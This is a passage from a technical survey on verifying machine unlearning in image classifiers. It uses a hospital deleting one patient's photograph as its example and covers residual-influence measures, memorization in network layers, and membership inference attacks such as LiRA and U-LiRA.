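A classifier can still predict the correct label after its confidence has changed a lot. *Attribute-to-Delete* (Georgiev, Rinberg and colleagues, 2024) therefore compares margins, which measure how far a classifier favours the correct class over the others. For each image, it computes the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the margins of 100 unlearned models and those of 100 retrained models. This measure, called KLoM, is zero if the two distributions are identical and grows as they separate. The paper reports its 95th percentile over the forget set, the retain set and new images, because an average could obscure a large effect on a few images. *Ascent Fails to Forget* (2025) applies KLoM to forget sets of only ten random examples, which is close to the scale of a single deletion.

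KLoM also has a noise floor. Fitting normal curves to the margins of two groups of 100 models from the same distribution gives a divergence of about 0.02 on average. A real shift of one fifth of a standard deviation would add another 0.02, so a comparison with 100 models per side can easily miss an effect of that size on one image.

### Comparing feature spaces

The deletion-only model and a retrained model can give the same outputs even if their encoders differ, and the difference may matter later, for instance if engineers add new units. Since coordinates in two feature spaces are not comparable, the hospital can compare lists of neighbours instead. It can find the ten retained images nearest to the withdrawn photograph in the deletion-only model and count how many of them are also among the ten nearest in a retrained model. The overlap between two retrained models serves as the baseline,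 because it shows how much the lists vary between retraining runs.

Researchers also compare whole feature spaces with centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures how closely the similarities among a set of images in one network match those in another. Lee, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Erase at the Core*, removed 100 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes and counted a lower CKA with the original network as better forgetting. Their method scored 38.7, on a scale where 100 means identical, while the retrained network scored 86.2. Judged against retraining, their method changed the features far too much, although it came close to the retrained network on a measure of how much information the features contain about the forgotten labels. Deleting a single photograph is likely to shift CKA very little, so the photograph's own list of neighbours is probably a more sensitive measure of one deletion.

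Another common test is the linear probe. The tester freezes the encoder, trains a new linear classifier on its features and measures the accuracy. Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026), in *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, used probes on networks that were supposed to have forgotten one class of CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. They also assigned each image to the nearest class mean in feature space. These are some of their results for the forgotten class:

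| Accuracy on the forgotten class | Network's own output | Linear probe | Nearest class mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 94.0% | 94.0% | 94.0% |
| Retrained without the class | 0% | 77.4% | 47.1% |
| Unlearning with random labels | 0% | 92.5% | 80.3% |
| Unlearning by raising the loss on the class | 0% | 67.1% | 52.0% |

The retrained network had no training examples from the class, but the features it learned from the other nine classes still distinguish it fairly well. On CIFAR-100, the probe scored 85.2% on the missing class with the retrained network, compared with 75.0% with the original. High probe accuracy alone is therefore not evidence of residual influence. For the random-label method in the table, the evidence is that the probe scored 15 points higher than it did with the retrained network.

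Such class-level results do not transfer directly to one photograph. A network retrained without the melanoma class has no melanoma output, so its accuracy on melanomas is zero. *Unlearning via Sparse Representations* (2023) therefore disables units until accuracy on the forgotten class reaches 0% and counts this as complete unlearning. That target would go too far for one photograph, because a network retrained without it may well still label it correctly. A probe's accuracy on the melanoma class does not isolate one photograph's effect either, because it mostly reflects the photographs that remain. The hospital would have to train the probe on the retain set alone, test it on the withdrawn photograph, and repeat this across many deletion-only and retrained models.

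### Rebuilding a deleted prototype

If an encoder still gives similar vectors to the images behind a deleted prototype, an attacker may be able to rebuild the prototype. *Unlearning's Blind Spots* (Ha, Park and Yoon, 2026) calls this the prototypical relearning attack. The attacker needs access to the model's weights and a few images of the forgotten class, and computes the images' mean feature vector $p$, as Snell and colleagues do for each class. The attacker then gives the class a new output with weights $2p$ and constant $-\lVert p\rVert^2$. This is equivalent to classifying by squared distance to $p$, because $2p\cdot f(x)-\lVert p\rVert^2$ differs from $-\lVert f(x)-p\rVert^2$ only by a term that is the same for all classes. Finally, the attacker blends the new weights with the unlearned model's existing weights for the class to limit the damage to other classes. Ha and colleagues report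 that the attack restores much of the lost accuracy with a handful of images and can work with just one.

A deleted exemplar unit is easy to restore. Anyone who has the photograph and can edit the memory can run the photograph through the unchanged encoder, get exactly the old vector and store it again. This doesn't measure residual influence, because an encoder retrained without the photograph also produces a vector for it. A useful test would rebuild the unit in both the deletion-only and retrained models, then compare how well the new units recognize other pictures, such as a second photograph of the same lesion. The retrained model is needed for comparison because a model can recognize images of a class it never trained on. In Gao and colleagues' results, the retrained model correctly classified 47% of the images of such a class by their distance to the class mean.

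Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues, in *From Dormant to Deleted*, ran a relearning test on individual examples instead of whole classes. They tried to unlearn 500 unusual airplane images from a CIFAR-10 network while keeping the other airplanes. Several methods lowered accuracy on those images to about 50%, the same as in a network retrained without them. They then trained both kinds of network further, using only the retain set. Accuracy on the forgotten images rose to nearly 100% in the unlearned networks but stayed at 50% in the retrained one. The weights had differed greatly even though the accuracies matched. When the forgotten images were typical, the unlearned and retrained networks behaved alike.

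A hospital could apply the same test to its deletion-only model by training it and the retrained reference a little further on the retain set, then comparing them again. An effect that is visible with 500 images may well be too small to see with one, so this test also needs many runs.

### Estimates without retraining

The influence functions of Koh and Liang avoid the cost of retraining. If $\theta$ is the vector of trained weights, $n$ the number of examples, $\ell_i$ the loss on example $i$ and $H$ the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss, then the weights after removal are approximately

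$$\theta' \approx \theta + \frac{1}{n}H^{-1}\nabla \ell_i(\theta)$$

The gradient gives the direction in which the loss on the example rises, and the inverse Hessian converts it into the distance the weights would move before the loss on the other examples stopped them. For an exemplar classifier, one could delete the exemplar's vote exactly and apply this estimate to the encoder. The formula would then estimate the effect that remains in the encoder after the deletion.

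The three-point example shows that the formula can fail even with a convex loss. If the loss is half the squared error, the Hessian is $14/3$ and the gradient for the third example is $45/14$. The predicted change in the encoder weight is $45/196 \approx 0.230$, but the true change is 0.643. At $x=2$ the formula predicts a residual of 0.053, but the true value is 0.199. These predictions are too small because the Hessian still includes the third example, which supplies 9/14 of it. In a large dataset most examples supply a tiny fraction, but an unusual one can supply much more, and unusual examples are often the ones a network memorizes.

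Deep networks violate the other assumptions too. Their Hessians often cannot be inverted, as *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) points out. The paper proposes replacing the inverse with statistics from many random samples of weights near the trained ones, and this performs about as well as the best classical approximations. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) adds that engineers rarely train networks to a minimum, and that the usual repairs to the Hessian change what the formula estimates.

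Sindlinger and colleagues also tested influence functions with controlled retraining. They trained pairs of small language models, one on the full text and one on the text without any sentences that had a certain grammatical feature or supported a certain fact. By comparing the two models, they found which test answers depended on the removed sentences, and then checked whether influence functions ranked those sentences highly. On average the top-ranked sentences were relevant, but many did not contain the feature or fact, and the results varied with the method, the size of the model and the kind of property. The experiment used text and removed large groups of sentences, so its results are little help in estimating the size of the error for one photograph. They do suggest that a low influence score is weak evidence that nothing remains of an example.

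Mlodozeniec and colleagues are more optimistic. They prove, under certain assumptions but without requiring a convex loss, that influence functions approximate the result of a more careful method called unrolled differentiation. That method follows the sensitivity $r_t$ of the weights to one example through every training step:

$$r_{t+1} = (I-\eta H_t)\,r_t + \eta\,g_t$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix, $\eta$ is the step size, and $H_t$ is the Hessian on the current batch. $g_t$ is the example's share of the batch gradient, which is zero when the example is not in the batch. The formula describes how a photograph's effect persists through updates on batches that don't include it. In a test on a small regression dataset about concrete, the predicted distribution of outputs was closer to the true retrained distribution than the original models' outputs were. But the method takes more computation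 than influence functions and still starts from real training runs.

Engineers can also train many models on random subsets, as Feldman and Zhang did, and fit a datamodel, which is a linear formula that predicts a model's output on one image from the list of training examples in its subset. Georgiev and colleagues used datamodels for unlearning. They adjusted a trained network until its outputs matched those the datamodel predicted for a retrained one, and this worked nearly as well as using the outputs of truly retrained networks. However, a datamodel can miss the effect of a single deletion because the fit includes a penalty that sets small coefficients to exactly zero. A predicted influence of zero may mean only that the true influence was small.

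### Distance between weights

Comparing the weights of the deletion-only model with those of a retrained one would be simpler still, but the distance between weights doesn't reliably show whether outputs differ. In the three-point example, encoders with weights 1 and −1 are 2 apart but give the same output for every input, because the classifier uses only squared distances. The encoder weights of the deletion-only and retrained models are only 0.643 apart, and their outputs differ.

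Weights are also poor evidence of which data went into training. *ESC*, by Lee, Park and colleagues, cites a theoretical result by Thudi and colleagues that different datasets can lead to similar weights. If the third training example were (3, 3) instead of (3, 0), least squares would give an encoder weight of 1 with or without it. Deleting that exemplar would leave none of its influence behind, even though the encoder had trained on it.

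In experiments by Siddiqui and colleagues, unlearned networks whose weights were further from the original weights better resisted the return of forgotten images, and new methods that deliberately pushed the weights away improved this resistance. But distance alone is not enough to measure what remains. In the three-point example, reversing the sign of the encoder weight moves it by 0.714, further than retraining does, yet leaves every output of the deletion-only model unchanged.

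## How much of an example's influence lies in the feature layers?

Training thousands of whole networks takes a lot of computation, so Feldman and Zhang also tried keeping one encoder and retraining only the last layer. This failed to find the memorized examples, which suggests that most of their influence lies in the encoder.

### Retraining only the last layer

Feldman and Zhang trained one ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer image network, on all of CIFAR-100's training images and saved the output of its second-to-last layer as each image's feature vector. On these fixed vectors they trained 4,000 linear classifiers, each from random starting weights and on its own random 70% of the images. They computed memorization scores by the same subsampling method as before. This cut the training time by a factor of 720. The approach was plausible because the last layer has more than 200,000 weights,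 so it could in principle memorize many labels by itself.

| What Feldman and Zhang retrained on each 70% subset | Examples with a memorization score above 0.25 | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The whole network | 18,099 | 72.3% |
| Only the last layer | 38 | 75.8% |

The original network, trained on all the images, reached 75.9% accuracy. Leaving 30% of the images out of the last layer's training therefore lowered accuracy by about 0.1 percentage points, while leaving them out of the whole network's training lowered it by 3.6.

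Suppose an example's memorization score is 0.9 with whole networks and 0.2 with the last layer alone. Removing the example from all training lowers the chance of a correct answer by 0.9, but removing it from only the last layer's training lowers it by 0.2. The other 0.7 remains because the encoder was trained on the example. This subtraction is approximate, since the fixed encoder was trained on all the images and the retrained networks on only 70% of them. The two counts also can't be used to calculate the encoder's percentage share, because an example that scores 0.26 with whole networks and 0.24 with the last layer alone drops out of the second count even though its encoder share is tiny. But all except 38 examples scored 0.25 or less with the last layer alone, so the encoder's share must be larger than the last layer's for nearly every strongly memorized example.

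Refitting the whole decision layer without a photograph removes it more thoroughly than deleting one exemplar unit, so if most of the photograph's effect survives the refit, most of it probably survives deletion too. Feldman and Zhang's explanation is that the trained encoder places a memorized image close to other images of its class. Suppose the withdrawn photograph shows a melanoma that looks like a harmless mole. An encoder trained on it may have moved its vector among the other melanomas. If so, its four nearest neighbours after the deletion are all melanomas, and melanoma wins under the rank rule by 1.28 to 0. An encoder that never saw the photograph might put three moles nearest to it and a melanoma fourth, and mole would win by 1.08 to 0.20.

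The experiment used one dataset and one architecture, and all 4,000 classifiers shared a single encoder, so any peculiarity of that encoder's training run affected every score. It also used a linear layer in place of an exemplar classifier's stored entries. A linear layer has one set of weights per class and can't look up a single image, whereas an intact memory finds the photograph's own entry at distance zero, so deleting that entry could change more answers than the figure of 38 suggests.

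The memorization score also measures only the effect on the example's own label. Evidence for effects on other images comes from the test accuracy above and the high-influence pairs. Feldman and Zhang found 1,015 such pairs on CIFAR-100 when they trained whole networks, and in most of them the training and test images looked alike. When they trained only the last layer, they found 457 pairs, most of which showed no visual similarity. So an unusual photograph also seems to help the network classify similar images mainly through the encoder.

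### When the forget set is a whole class

Refitting the output layer can give the opposite impression when engineers remove an entire class. *Do unlearning algorithms learn the right features?* (2026) compares unlearning methods on a small vision transformer, an image network built from attention layers, trained on CIFAR-100. After unlearning, the experimenters discarded the output layer, froze the encoder and trained a new output layer on the retain set. Accuracy on the forget set fell to essentially zero for every method, including one whose original output layer still recognized the forgotten images almost as well as before unlearning. All the models looked like the retrained one on this test, although their features still differed from that model's.

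One would expect a near-zero score if the new output layer is trained without any examples of the forgotten class. But when the hospital withdraws one melanoma photograph, other patients' photographs still have the melanoma label, so whatever the encoder learned from the withdrawn photograph can still affect the output.

To find what the encoder retains about a removed class, the tester has to train the new layer with that class's labels. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) does this with linear probes. After each of four unlearning methods, the network's own accuracy on the forgotten class was 0.02% or less, but probes on its features scored between 70.2% and 83.4%. A probe on the retrained network scored 45.1%, so at least 25 points of the probes' accuracy came from features that retraining would not have produced. After another method, the probe scored 46.0%, which shows that unlearning can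 change the features enough to nearly close this gap.

*FG-OrIU* (2026) includes a case very close to deleting all of a class's prototype units. It sets the forgotten classes' output-layer weights to zero and changes nothing else. A new output layer trained on all the data then recovers those classes easily, because the features are intact. Some of that recovery would also be possible if the network had been retrained without those classes.

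### Deep layers or scattered neurons

The last-layer experiment shows that most memorization happens before the last layer, but it does not identify which earlier layers are involved. If a few layers held nearly all of the memorization, the hospital could delete the unit and then retrain only those layers.

Stephenson, Padhy and colleagues (2021), in *On the Geometry of Generalization and Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, argue that memorization occurs mainly in the deeper layers. They gave half of the CIFAR-100 training images randomly chosen labels and trained VGG-16, a 16-layer network, until it had learned the random labels too. At each layer they measured how easily a flat boundary can separate the classes' clouds of feature vectors, grouping the randomly labelled images once by their random labels and once by their true labels.

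When test accuracy peaked, no layer separated the random labels much better than the theoretical minimum. By the end of training, the later layers had abruptly become better at separating images by random label and worse at separating them by true label. The early layers had hardly changed and still grouped the images by what they showed. Stephenson and colleagues then reset the finished network's layers, one at a time, to their weights from earlier in training. Resetting only the last convolutional layer, while the three linear layers after it kept their final weights, gave a model with more than 90% of the best early-stopped network's test accuracy.

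Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023), in *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, reached a different conclusion with several tests. They gave 10% of the training images a wrong label and trained networks of three architectures on CIFAR-10, MNIST and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. No layer stood out as receiving much more of its gradient from the mislabelled images than from the other images. Resetting the final layers to their weights from an earlier epoch, before the network had learned most of the wrong labels, had little effect on how often it predicted those labels.

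Their retraining test is the closest to the hospital's situation. They reset one layer of a trained ResNet-9 to its initial random weights, froze the others, and retrained the reset layer on correctly labelled images only. For most layers, including the last few, the network again gave nearly 100% of the mislabelled images their wrong labels, so the other layers must have held enough information to reproduce them. Maini and colleagues point out that failure to reproduce the labels would not prove that the other layers lacked this information. When one layer of an MNIST model was retrained, accuracy on the mislabelled images passed 70% and then ended below 10%, which may mean only that training settled on a different solution.

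They also searched for the smallest set of neurons (whole channels, in convolutional layers) they could switch off to change the network's answer on one image. The set averaged 5.1 neurons for a mislabelled image and 15.7 for a correctly labelled one. For both kinds of image, these neurons lay in many layers.

The two groups used different amounts of label noise. Stephenson and colleagues measured the geometry of each layer's output and test accuracy, while Maini and colleagues measured accuracy on the mislabelled images themselves. A layer's output also depends on all the layers before it, so a pattern that first becomes visible in a deep layer may have built up gradually in earlier weights. On either account, deleting an exemplar unit leaves the memorizing weights untouched, because even the last convolutional layer belongs to the encoder. The disagreement does matter for repair. If Stephenson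 and colleagues are right, retraining one deep layer might remove much of the example's influence, but the retraining test of Maini and colleagues is fairly direct evidence that it often would not.

Maini and colleagues could move memorization to chosen neurons only by changing how they trained the network. They gave each image a few neurons that were active only when that image was in the batch, and all images shared the remaining neurons. When they switched off all the image-specific neurons of a CIFAR-10 network, accuracy on the mislabelled images fell from 99.3% to 3.1%. Accuracy on the correctly labelled training images fell from 99.9% to 90.8%, and test accuracy rose from 79.3% to 82.7%.

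### Later studies, with and without labels

*What is the role of memorization in Continual Learning?* (2025) still finds no consensus on which parts of a network memorize. Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, partly reconcile the conflicting views. They added 500 images of pure noise with random labels to CIFAR-10 and trained a ResNet-20 until it classified every training image correctly. For each layer they computed the Fisher information, a matrix that measures how strongly the outputs respond to small weight changes in each direction. Because the matrix is an average over the dataset, a direction that matters for many images gets a higher value than one that matters for only one.

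With only about the 45 strongest directions kept in the first layer, accuracy on ordinary images was close to its maximum, but the network recognized fewer than 30% of the noise images. In the last layer, accuracy on both kinds of image rose together as more directions were kept. By that depth, the network represents memorized and ordinary images in much the same way, which fits Feldman and Zhang's explanation. Bernstein and colleagues call memorization "both diffuse and localizable".

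This method does not yet remove one memorized image without damaging others. When Bernstein and colleagues removed the nine directions most important to a single noise image, average accuracy on the whole set of noise images fell from 100% to 75.6%. They say that their method does not support deleting individual examples and that the pattern across layers may differ in larger networks. For image generators, *Finding DoRI* (2025) calls it an illusion that particular layers hold memorized images.

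All these classifiers learned from labels, but an exemplar memory can also use a self-supervised encoder, which trains on unlabelled images. Such an encoder often learns to give similar vectors to two altered versions of the same picture, such as two crops. In *Localizing Memorization in SSL Vision Encoders*, Wang, Dziedzic and colleagues (2024) scored memorization of a picture by how much more closely the two versions' vectors match in an encoder trained on it than in one that was not. The score runs from 0, for no memorization, to 1. In a ResNet-9 trained on CIFAR-10, the average over 100 random training images was 0.091 after the first layer and 0.311 at the end, and nearly every convolutional layer added about 0.03. Neurons that responded strongly to one particular image occurred throughout the encoder.

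The layers also differed in which images they memorized most. The hundred highest-scoring images overlapped by 94% between the last two convolutional layers, but by only 16% between the first and last. So even if a hospital trained its encoder without diagnoses, the encoder would still contain a trace of the withdrawn photograph, and retraining one layer would probably miss part of it.

CLIP learns from captions instead of class labels. Its image and text encoders are trained together to give a picture and its caption similar vectors. Wang, Dziedzic and colleagues (2025) found in *Captured by Captions* that neurons in CLIP's early layers respond mostly to groups of images, as in a network trained on labels. In its later layers, neurons respond to individual images more than in a self-supervised encoder but less than in a network trained on labels.

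### Which examples leave the most behind

Stephenson and colleagues show that early in training, the gradients from randomly labelled images largely cancel out because these images have few features in common. The network first learns what many images share and fits the exceptions later. Once it has learned the shared features, a typical melanoma causes little error and barely changes the weights, while exceptions still cause large errors. In Maini and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, the 10% of images with wrong labels contributed as much to the size of the gradient as the other 90% combined.

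Mislabelled examples probably leave the largest residual on their own image. Suppose the hospital had filed a photograph of a harmless mole under melanoma and later deleted its exemplar unit. The encoder may still place the photograph among the melanomas, so the model would still classify it as melanoma, while a retrained network would probably classify it as a mole. This is likely because Maini and colleagues found that a layer trained only on correct labels still gave the wrong ones. The CLIP experiment showed the same tendency with captions. When Wang and colleagues shuffled the captions of 500 training pictures, those pictures had an average memorization score of 0.586, compared with 0.440 for pictures with correct captions.

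Some atypical images with correct labels are also among those Feldman and Zhang scored highest. Maini and colleagues repeated their retraining test without any wrong labels, resetting one layer at a time and retraining it on typical images only. Whichever layer they reset, the network still classified all the atypical images correctly.

In the self-supervised ResNet-9, the 50 most memorized images had an average score of 0.817 at the last layer, compared with 0.086 for the 50 least memorized. Wang and colleagues chose both groups by memorization, so a large gap was inevitable, but the figures show how widely single images can differ within one encoder.

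Unlike a mislabeled photograph, a correctly labeled photograph of a rare lesion may help other patients, because it may be the network's only source for recognizing similar lesions. Of the 888 CIFAR-100 test images in Feldman and Zhang's high-influence pairs, 774 were paired with only one training image. When they removed ImageNet's training images with scores of at least 0.3, test accuracy fell by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for an equally large random set. If the hospital deletes the unit for its only photograph of a rare lesion, the influence that remains may still help the network recognize that lesion in the next patient who has one.

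After its unit is deleted, a typical photograph has little influence left on the prediction of its own label, because its total influence there was already close to zero and its neighbours predict the same label with or without it. Influence also depends on how varied the dataset is. Feldman and Zhang found only 35 high-influence pairs in MNIST, which has many examples of each digit and little variation among them, against 1,015 in CIFAR-100.

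Near-duplicates reduce the residual only if they stay in the retain set. If the patient withdraws two nearly identical photographs, the retrained network is trained on neither, and together they can leave a large residual even though each had a memorization score near zero. The hospital should therefore measure a single residual for all the photographs she withdraws.

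## What can membership inference show about a deleted exemplar?

The patient can't retrain the hospital's network to check whether her photograph still affects it, but she can try a membership inference attack, which means sending the photograph to the deletion-only model and looking for signs that the model trained on it. The strongest attacks still depend on the retraining comparison, but they use it to judge whether a particular model trained on a particular image.

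### From confidence to a likelihood ratio

Networks tend to be more confident about images they trained on. The simplest attacks therefore apply the same rule to every image, such as treating any confidence above 0.9 as a sign that the image was in the training data. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations*, call these population attacks. Such attacks work poorly when some images are harder to classify than others. A network may assign 0.99 confidence to a typical mole it did not train on and only 0.6 to an unusual melanoma from its training data.

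Per-example attacks set a separate standard for each image. The best known is LiRA, the likelihood ratio attack of Carlini and colleagues:

1. Train many shadow models, which are networks with the same design and training procedure as the model under attack. Include the photograph in the training data of half of them.
2. Run the photograph through every shadow model and record $p$, the probability of the correct label. Convert it to the logit $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which spreads out values close to 0 and 1.
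3. Fit one normal curve to the logits from the models that trained on the photograph and another to the rest.
4. Compute the logit $o$ of the model under attack and compare the heights of the two curves at that point:

$$\Lambda = \frac{\mathcal{N}(o;\,\mu_{\text{in}},\sigma_{\text{in}}^2)}{\mathcal{N}(o;\,\mu_{\text{out}},\sigma_{\text{out}}^2)}$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are each group's mean and standard deviation. If membership and non-membership were equally likely beforehand, the probability of membership is now $\Lambda/(1+\Lambda)$.

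By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a test based on the true likelihood ratio catches at least as many members as any other test with the same false-alarm rate. LiRA approximates that ratio, because it reduces each model to a single number and assumes those numbers follow normal distributions.

### Why the shadow models must lose the unit too

In an exemplar classifier, a shadow model trained on the photograph also stores it, and the stored unit contributes to the model's confidence. The hospital's model no longer has that unit. Suppose the logits average 4.0 in models with the unit, 2.2 in the same models after deletion and 1.1 in retrained models, with a standard deviation of 0.6 in each group. The hospital's deletion-only model gives melanoma a probability of 0.92, a logit of 2.44. Ordinary LiRA compares models that still have the unit with retrained models and gives a membership probability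 of 29%, so the deletion seems to have worked. Comparing the models after deletion with retrained models instead gives a membership probability of 92%.

*Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning* (2023) describes its adaptation of LiRA to unlearning as probably the first. Hayes and colleagues call their version U-LiRA. Each shadow model that trained on the example then goes through the same unlearning procedure as the model under attack. For an exemplar classifier, that procedure only deletes a unit, so the hospital can reuse the models from its retraining comparison.

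To test U-LiRA, Hayes and colleagues trained 256 image networks on random halves of CIFAR-10. In each network they unlearned 40 random sets of 200 images from one class, which gave 10,240 unlearned models per method. Half served as shadow models and half as targets. Before unlearning, both U-LiRA and the best population attack were right more than 78% of the time. After the two most successful unlearning methods, the population attack's accuracy fell below 55%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. U-LiRA's advantage over guessing was two to three times as large. These methods adjust the weights of ordinary networks, so the numbers do not apply to deleted exemplars, but the results show that a weak attack can make unlearning look better than it is.

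U-LiRA's result for a single model can still be wrong. Hayes and colleagues took one image whose two curves were well separated and made 100 more models that had unlearned it, differing only in batch order. U-LiRA classified the image as never seen in ten of them. The normal curves can also fit badly, since unlearning may leave the logits in two clusters.

Zarifzadeh and colleagues proposed a robust attack, RMIA, in 2024 because training so many shadow models takes a lot of compute. RMIA divides the model's probability for the photograph by the average probability across a few reference models, and does the same for many other images. The score is the share of those images whose ratios are lower than the photograph's, usually by a set factor. If the model gives 0.92 and the reference average is 0.80, the photograph's ratio is 1.15. If 97% of the other images have lower ratios, the score is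 0.97. Because RMIA compares the photograph with other images, it does not need enough models to estimate a separate spread for each photograph. To use it on a deleted exemplar, the tester would first delete the unit from every reference model that has it.

*Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning* (2025) introduces RULI, which uses these attacks to measure separately, for each example, how well an unlearning method worked and how exposed the example is. *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* (2026) points out that an evaluator usually has more access than a real attacker, who may see only the model's outputs. The hospital can train hundreds of shadow models on its own data, while an outsider would need similar data and knowledge of the training procedure. An outsider's failed attack is therefore weaker evidence about the deletion than the hospital's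 own test.

### Exposed patients behind an average AUC

A membership inference attack can identify some members with near certainty even when its AUC is close to chance. For example, an attack that flags 5% of members and 0.1% of non-members, and ranks everyone else at random, has an AUC of about 0.52. If members and non-members are equally common, a flagged person is a member with probability $0.05/(0.05+0.001)$, or 98%. With 10,000 patients in the training data, the attack would correctly flag about 500 of them.

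The chance that a flag is right also depends on the prior odds. If only one candidate in a hundred was in the training data, the same flag is right about 34% of the time, still far above 1%. The share of members an attack catches at a fixed, very low false-alarm rate is a better summary than AUC. Measuring it takes many non-members, because at a rate of 0.1%, 1,000 of them produce only one false alarm.

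Even that summary averages over patients, and the withdrawn photograph may be one of the 500. For a single photograph, the hospital can calculate an AUC across models instead of across people. The photograph's logit averages 2.2 in deletion-only models and 1.1 in retrained models, with a standard deviation of 0.6 in each group. A random deletion-only model therefore gives it a higher logit than a random retrained model about 90% of the time, so its AUC is about 0.90, regardless of the average for the whole training set.

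Hayes and colleagues found that after every unlearning method they tried, some of the forgotten images were easier to detect as training data than before. One method, which raises the loss on the forget set while training further on the retain set, also made nearly 70% of the retained images in the tested class easier to detect. Deleting a unit involves no further training, but a hospital that then fine-tunes on the retain set could expose other patients in the same way.

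### What an attacker can observe

LiRA uses the model's probability for the correct label, so an attacker learns less from a service that returns only a diagnosis. An attacker who can read feature vectors learns more, for instance by comparing the vectors of two crops of the photograph, as in the memorization score for self-supervised encoders.

Some exemplar classifiers also explain a decision by reporting distances to their units. Before the deletion, a distance of zero to a stored unit reveals membership without any shadow models. After the deletion, distances to the surviving units can replace the logit in U-LiRA. Because distances are scaled differently in each network, a tester might divide the photograph's distance to the nearest melanoma by its distance to the nearest mole. If this ratio is consistently smaller in deletion-only models than in retrained ones, the old encoder still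 places the photograph closer to the melanomas because it was trained on it.

Membership inference reveals the most to someone who queried the model both before and after the deletion. *When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) studies an attacker who sends an example to both versions, joins or subtracts the two lists of class probabilities, and feeds the result to a second classifier. The attacker trains that classifier on the outputs of paired shadow models, one trained with an example and one without it. Against a decision tree that generalized well, this attack reached an AUC of 0.89, while an ordinary membership attack on the original model had an AUC near 0.5.

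The later model was retrained without the example, so the example had no influence on it. The leak came from the difference between the two versions. A successful before-and-after attack is therefore evidence that the example was once in the data, but not that the deletion was incomplete.

Deleting an exemplar unit leaves an especially clear trace. In a classifier that averages stored labels, let $F$ be the melanoma probability before the deletion and $D$ the probability afterwards. If the deleted entry was a melanoma, the formula of Wang and Sabuncu for the removed vote gives its share of the total weight:

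$$a = \frac{F-D}{1-D}$$

If the probability falls from 0.90 to 0.75, then $a = 0.15/0.25 = 0.6$. The deleted entry held 60% of the weight for this image, so it was probably the same photograph or one very like it. The probabilities of all the other diagnoses rise by the same factor, 2.5, which confirms the deleted entry's label. An attacker can do this arithmetic without training any model, provided nothing else changed between the two queries.

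Chen, Zhang and colleagues found that their attack still worked when the service revealed only its highest class probability, but failed when it revealed only the label. In the example above, the label is melanoma both times, so the two answers would be identical.

### What follows from a result, and what does not

A difference beyond the noise floor, whether positive or negative, counts as residual influence. A ProtoPNet that has lost three of its ten melanoma prototypes may be less confident about the photograph than a retrained one would be, and this lower confidence would also make the deletion detectable.

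A successful attack also puts a lower limit on how far the deletion falls short of retraining. Suppose an unlearning procedure guarantees that the probability of any outcome is at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ times its probability under retraining, plus a small allowance $\delta$. Georgiev and colleagues note that no attack's accuracy can then exceed $\tfrac{1}{2}e^{\varepsilon}+\delta$. With $\delta = 0$, the limit is 55% for $\varepsilon = 0.1$, and a measured accuracy of 65% means that $\varepsilon$ must be at least 0.26. An accuracy of 50% does not show that $\varepsilon$ is small, because a better attack might be more accurate.

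Even a perfect membership inference attack can miss a deleted example's remaining influence if it queries the model only at that example. In the three-point classifier, the deletion-only model and the retrained reference agree at the input 1.5 despite their different encoders. If the third example is moved to that input with its label still 0, least squares gives an encoder weight of 0.690 with the example and 1 without it. The two models' outputs then match at the deleted example's input, but at the input 2 they are 1.617 and 1.731, a residual of 0.114. In the hospital case, an attack can likewise find no trace of a deleted photograph that still affects a later patient's diagnosis.

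Nor does a positive verdict mean much without the retrained reference. Hsu, Niroula and colleagues (2026), in *The Unseen Threat*, removed half of one class from CIFAR-10 and used a common population attack, a classifier trained to tell training images from test images by the network's outputs. These are their averages over three runs:

| Network | Forget images with the correct label | Forget images that the attack took for training data |
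|---|---|---|
| Original | 100% | 99.9% |
| Retrained without the forget set | 90.5% | 77.5% |
| Last layers retrained from scratch on the retain set | 98.9% | 99.1% |
| Last layers fine-tuned on the retain set | 100% | 99.6% |

The retrained network had never trained on the forget images, yet the attack classified more than three quarters of them as training data. An auditor who saw only that figure would wrongly conclude that the network retained information about them. The evidence of residual influence is the gap of about 22 points between the retrained network and the two whose earlier layers stayed the same. Hsu and colleagues attribute this gap to information about the forget set in those earlier layers. Deleting an exemplar unit would also leave that information in place.

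### Noisy copies of the forgotten image

Two models can agree on a photograph but disagree on slightly altered versions of it. Hsu and colleagues measure this with a ratio they call residual knowledge:

$$r_\tau(x,y) = \frac{\Pr[m(x')=y]}{\Pr[a(x')=y]}$$

Here $m$ is the unlearned model, $a$ is the retrained one, and $x'$ is a copy of the image $x$ with random noise of size at most $\tau$. A ratio above 1 means the unlearned model correctly classifies more of the noisy copies than the retrained model does. The main experiments used 100 copies of each forgotten image.

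With noise of size 0.013, too little for a person to notice, 8.5% of the forgotten CIFAR-10 images had a ratio above 1 after an unlearning method that fine-tunes on the retain set with added noise. With noise of size 0.031, 7% did. In a reduced dataset of five classes with 200 training images each, the figures at those two noise sizes were 11% and 48% after a method based on a linear approximation of the network.

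In the CIFAR-10 result, too, the average hides differences between individual images. At the largest noise size, the unlearned network mislabelled 91% of the noisy copies, compared with 27% for the retrained network, so on average it had forgotten far too much. But it still recognized about 7% of the images better than the retrained network did.

It is unclear how much of this is residual influence, because Hsu and colleagues don't measure how much the ratio varies between retrained models. They compare the retrained model only with itself, which makes its ratio exactly 1.

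The ratio is also undefined when the retrained model gets every copy wrong, because the denominator is then zero. Hsu and colleagues report that no image had a ratio above 1 without noise. But in the reduced dataset, the unlearned network labelled 93% of the original forget images correctly and the retrained one 87%, so at least 6% were labelled correctly only by the unlearned network. A difference in probabilities, averaged over many models of each kind, would avoid both problems. The test could then be useful for a deleted exemplar, since it may detect a stretched melanoma region around a photograph that both kinds of model still label correctly.

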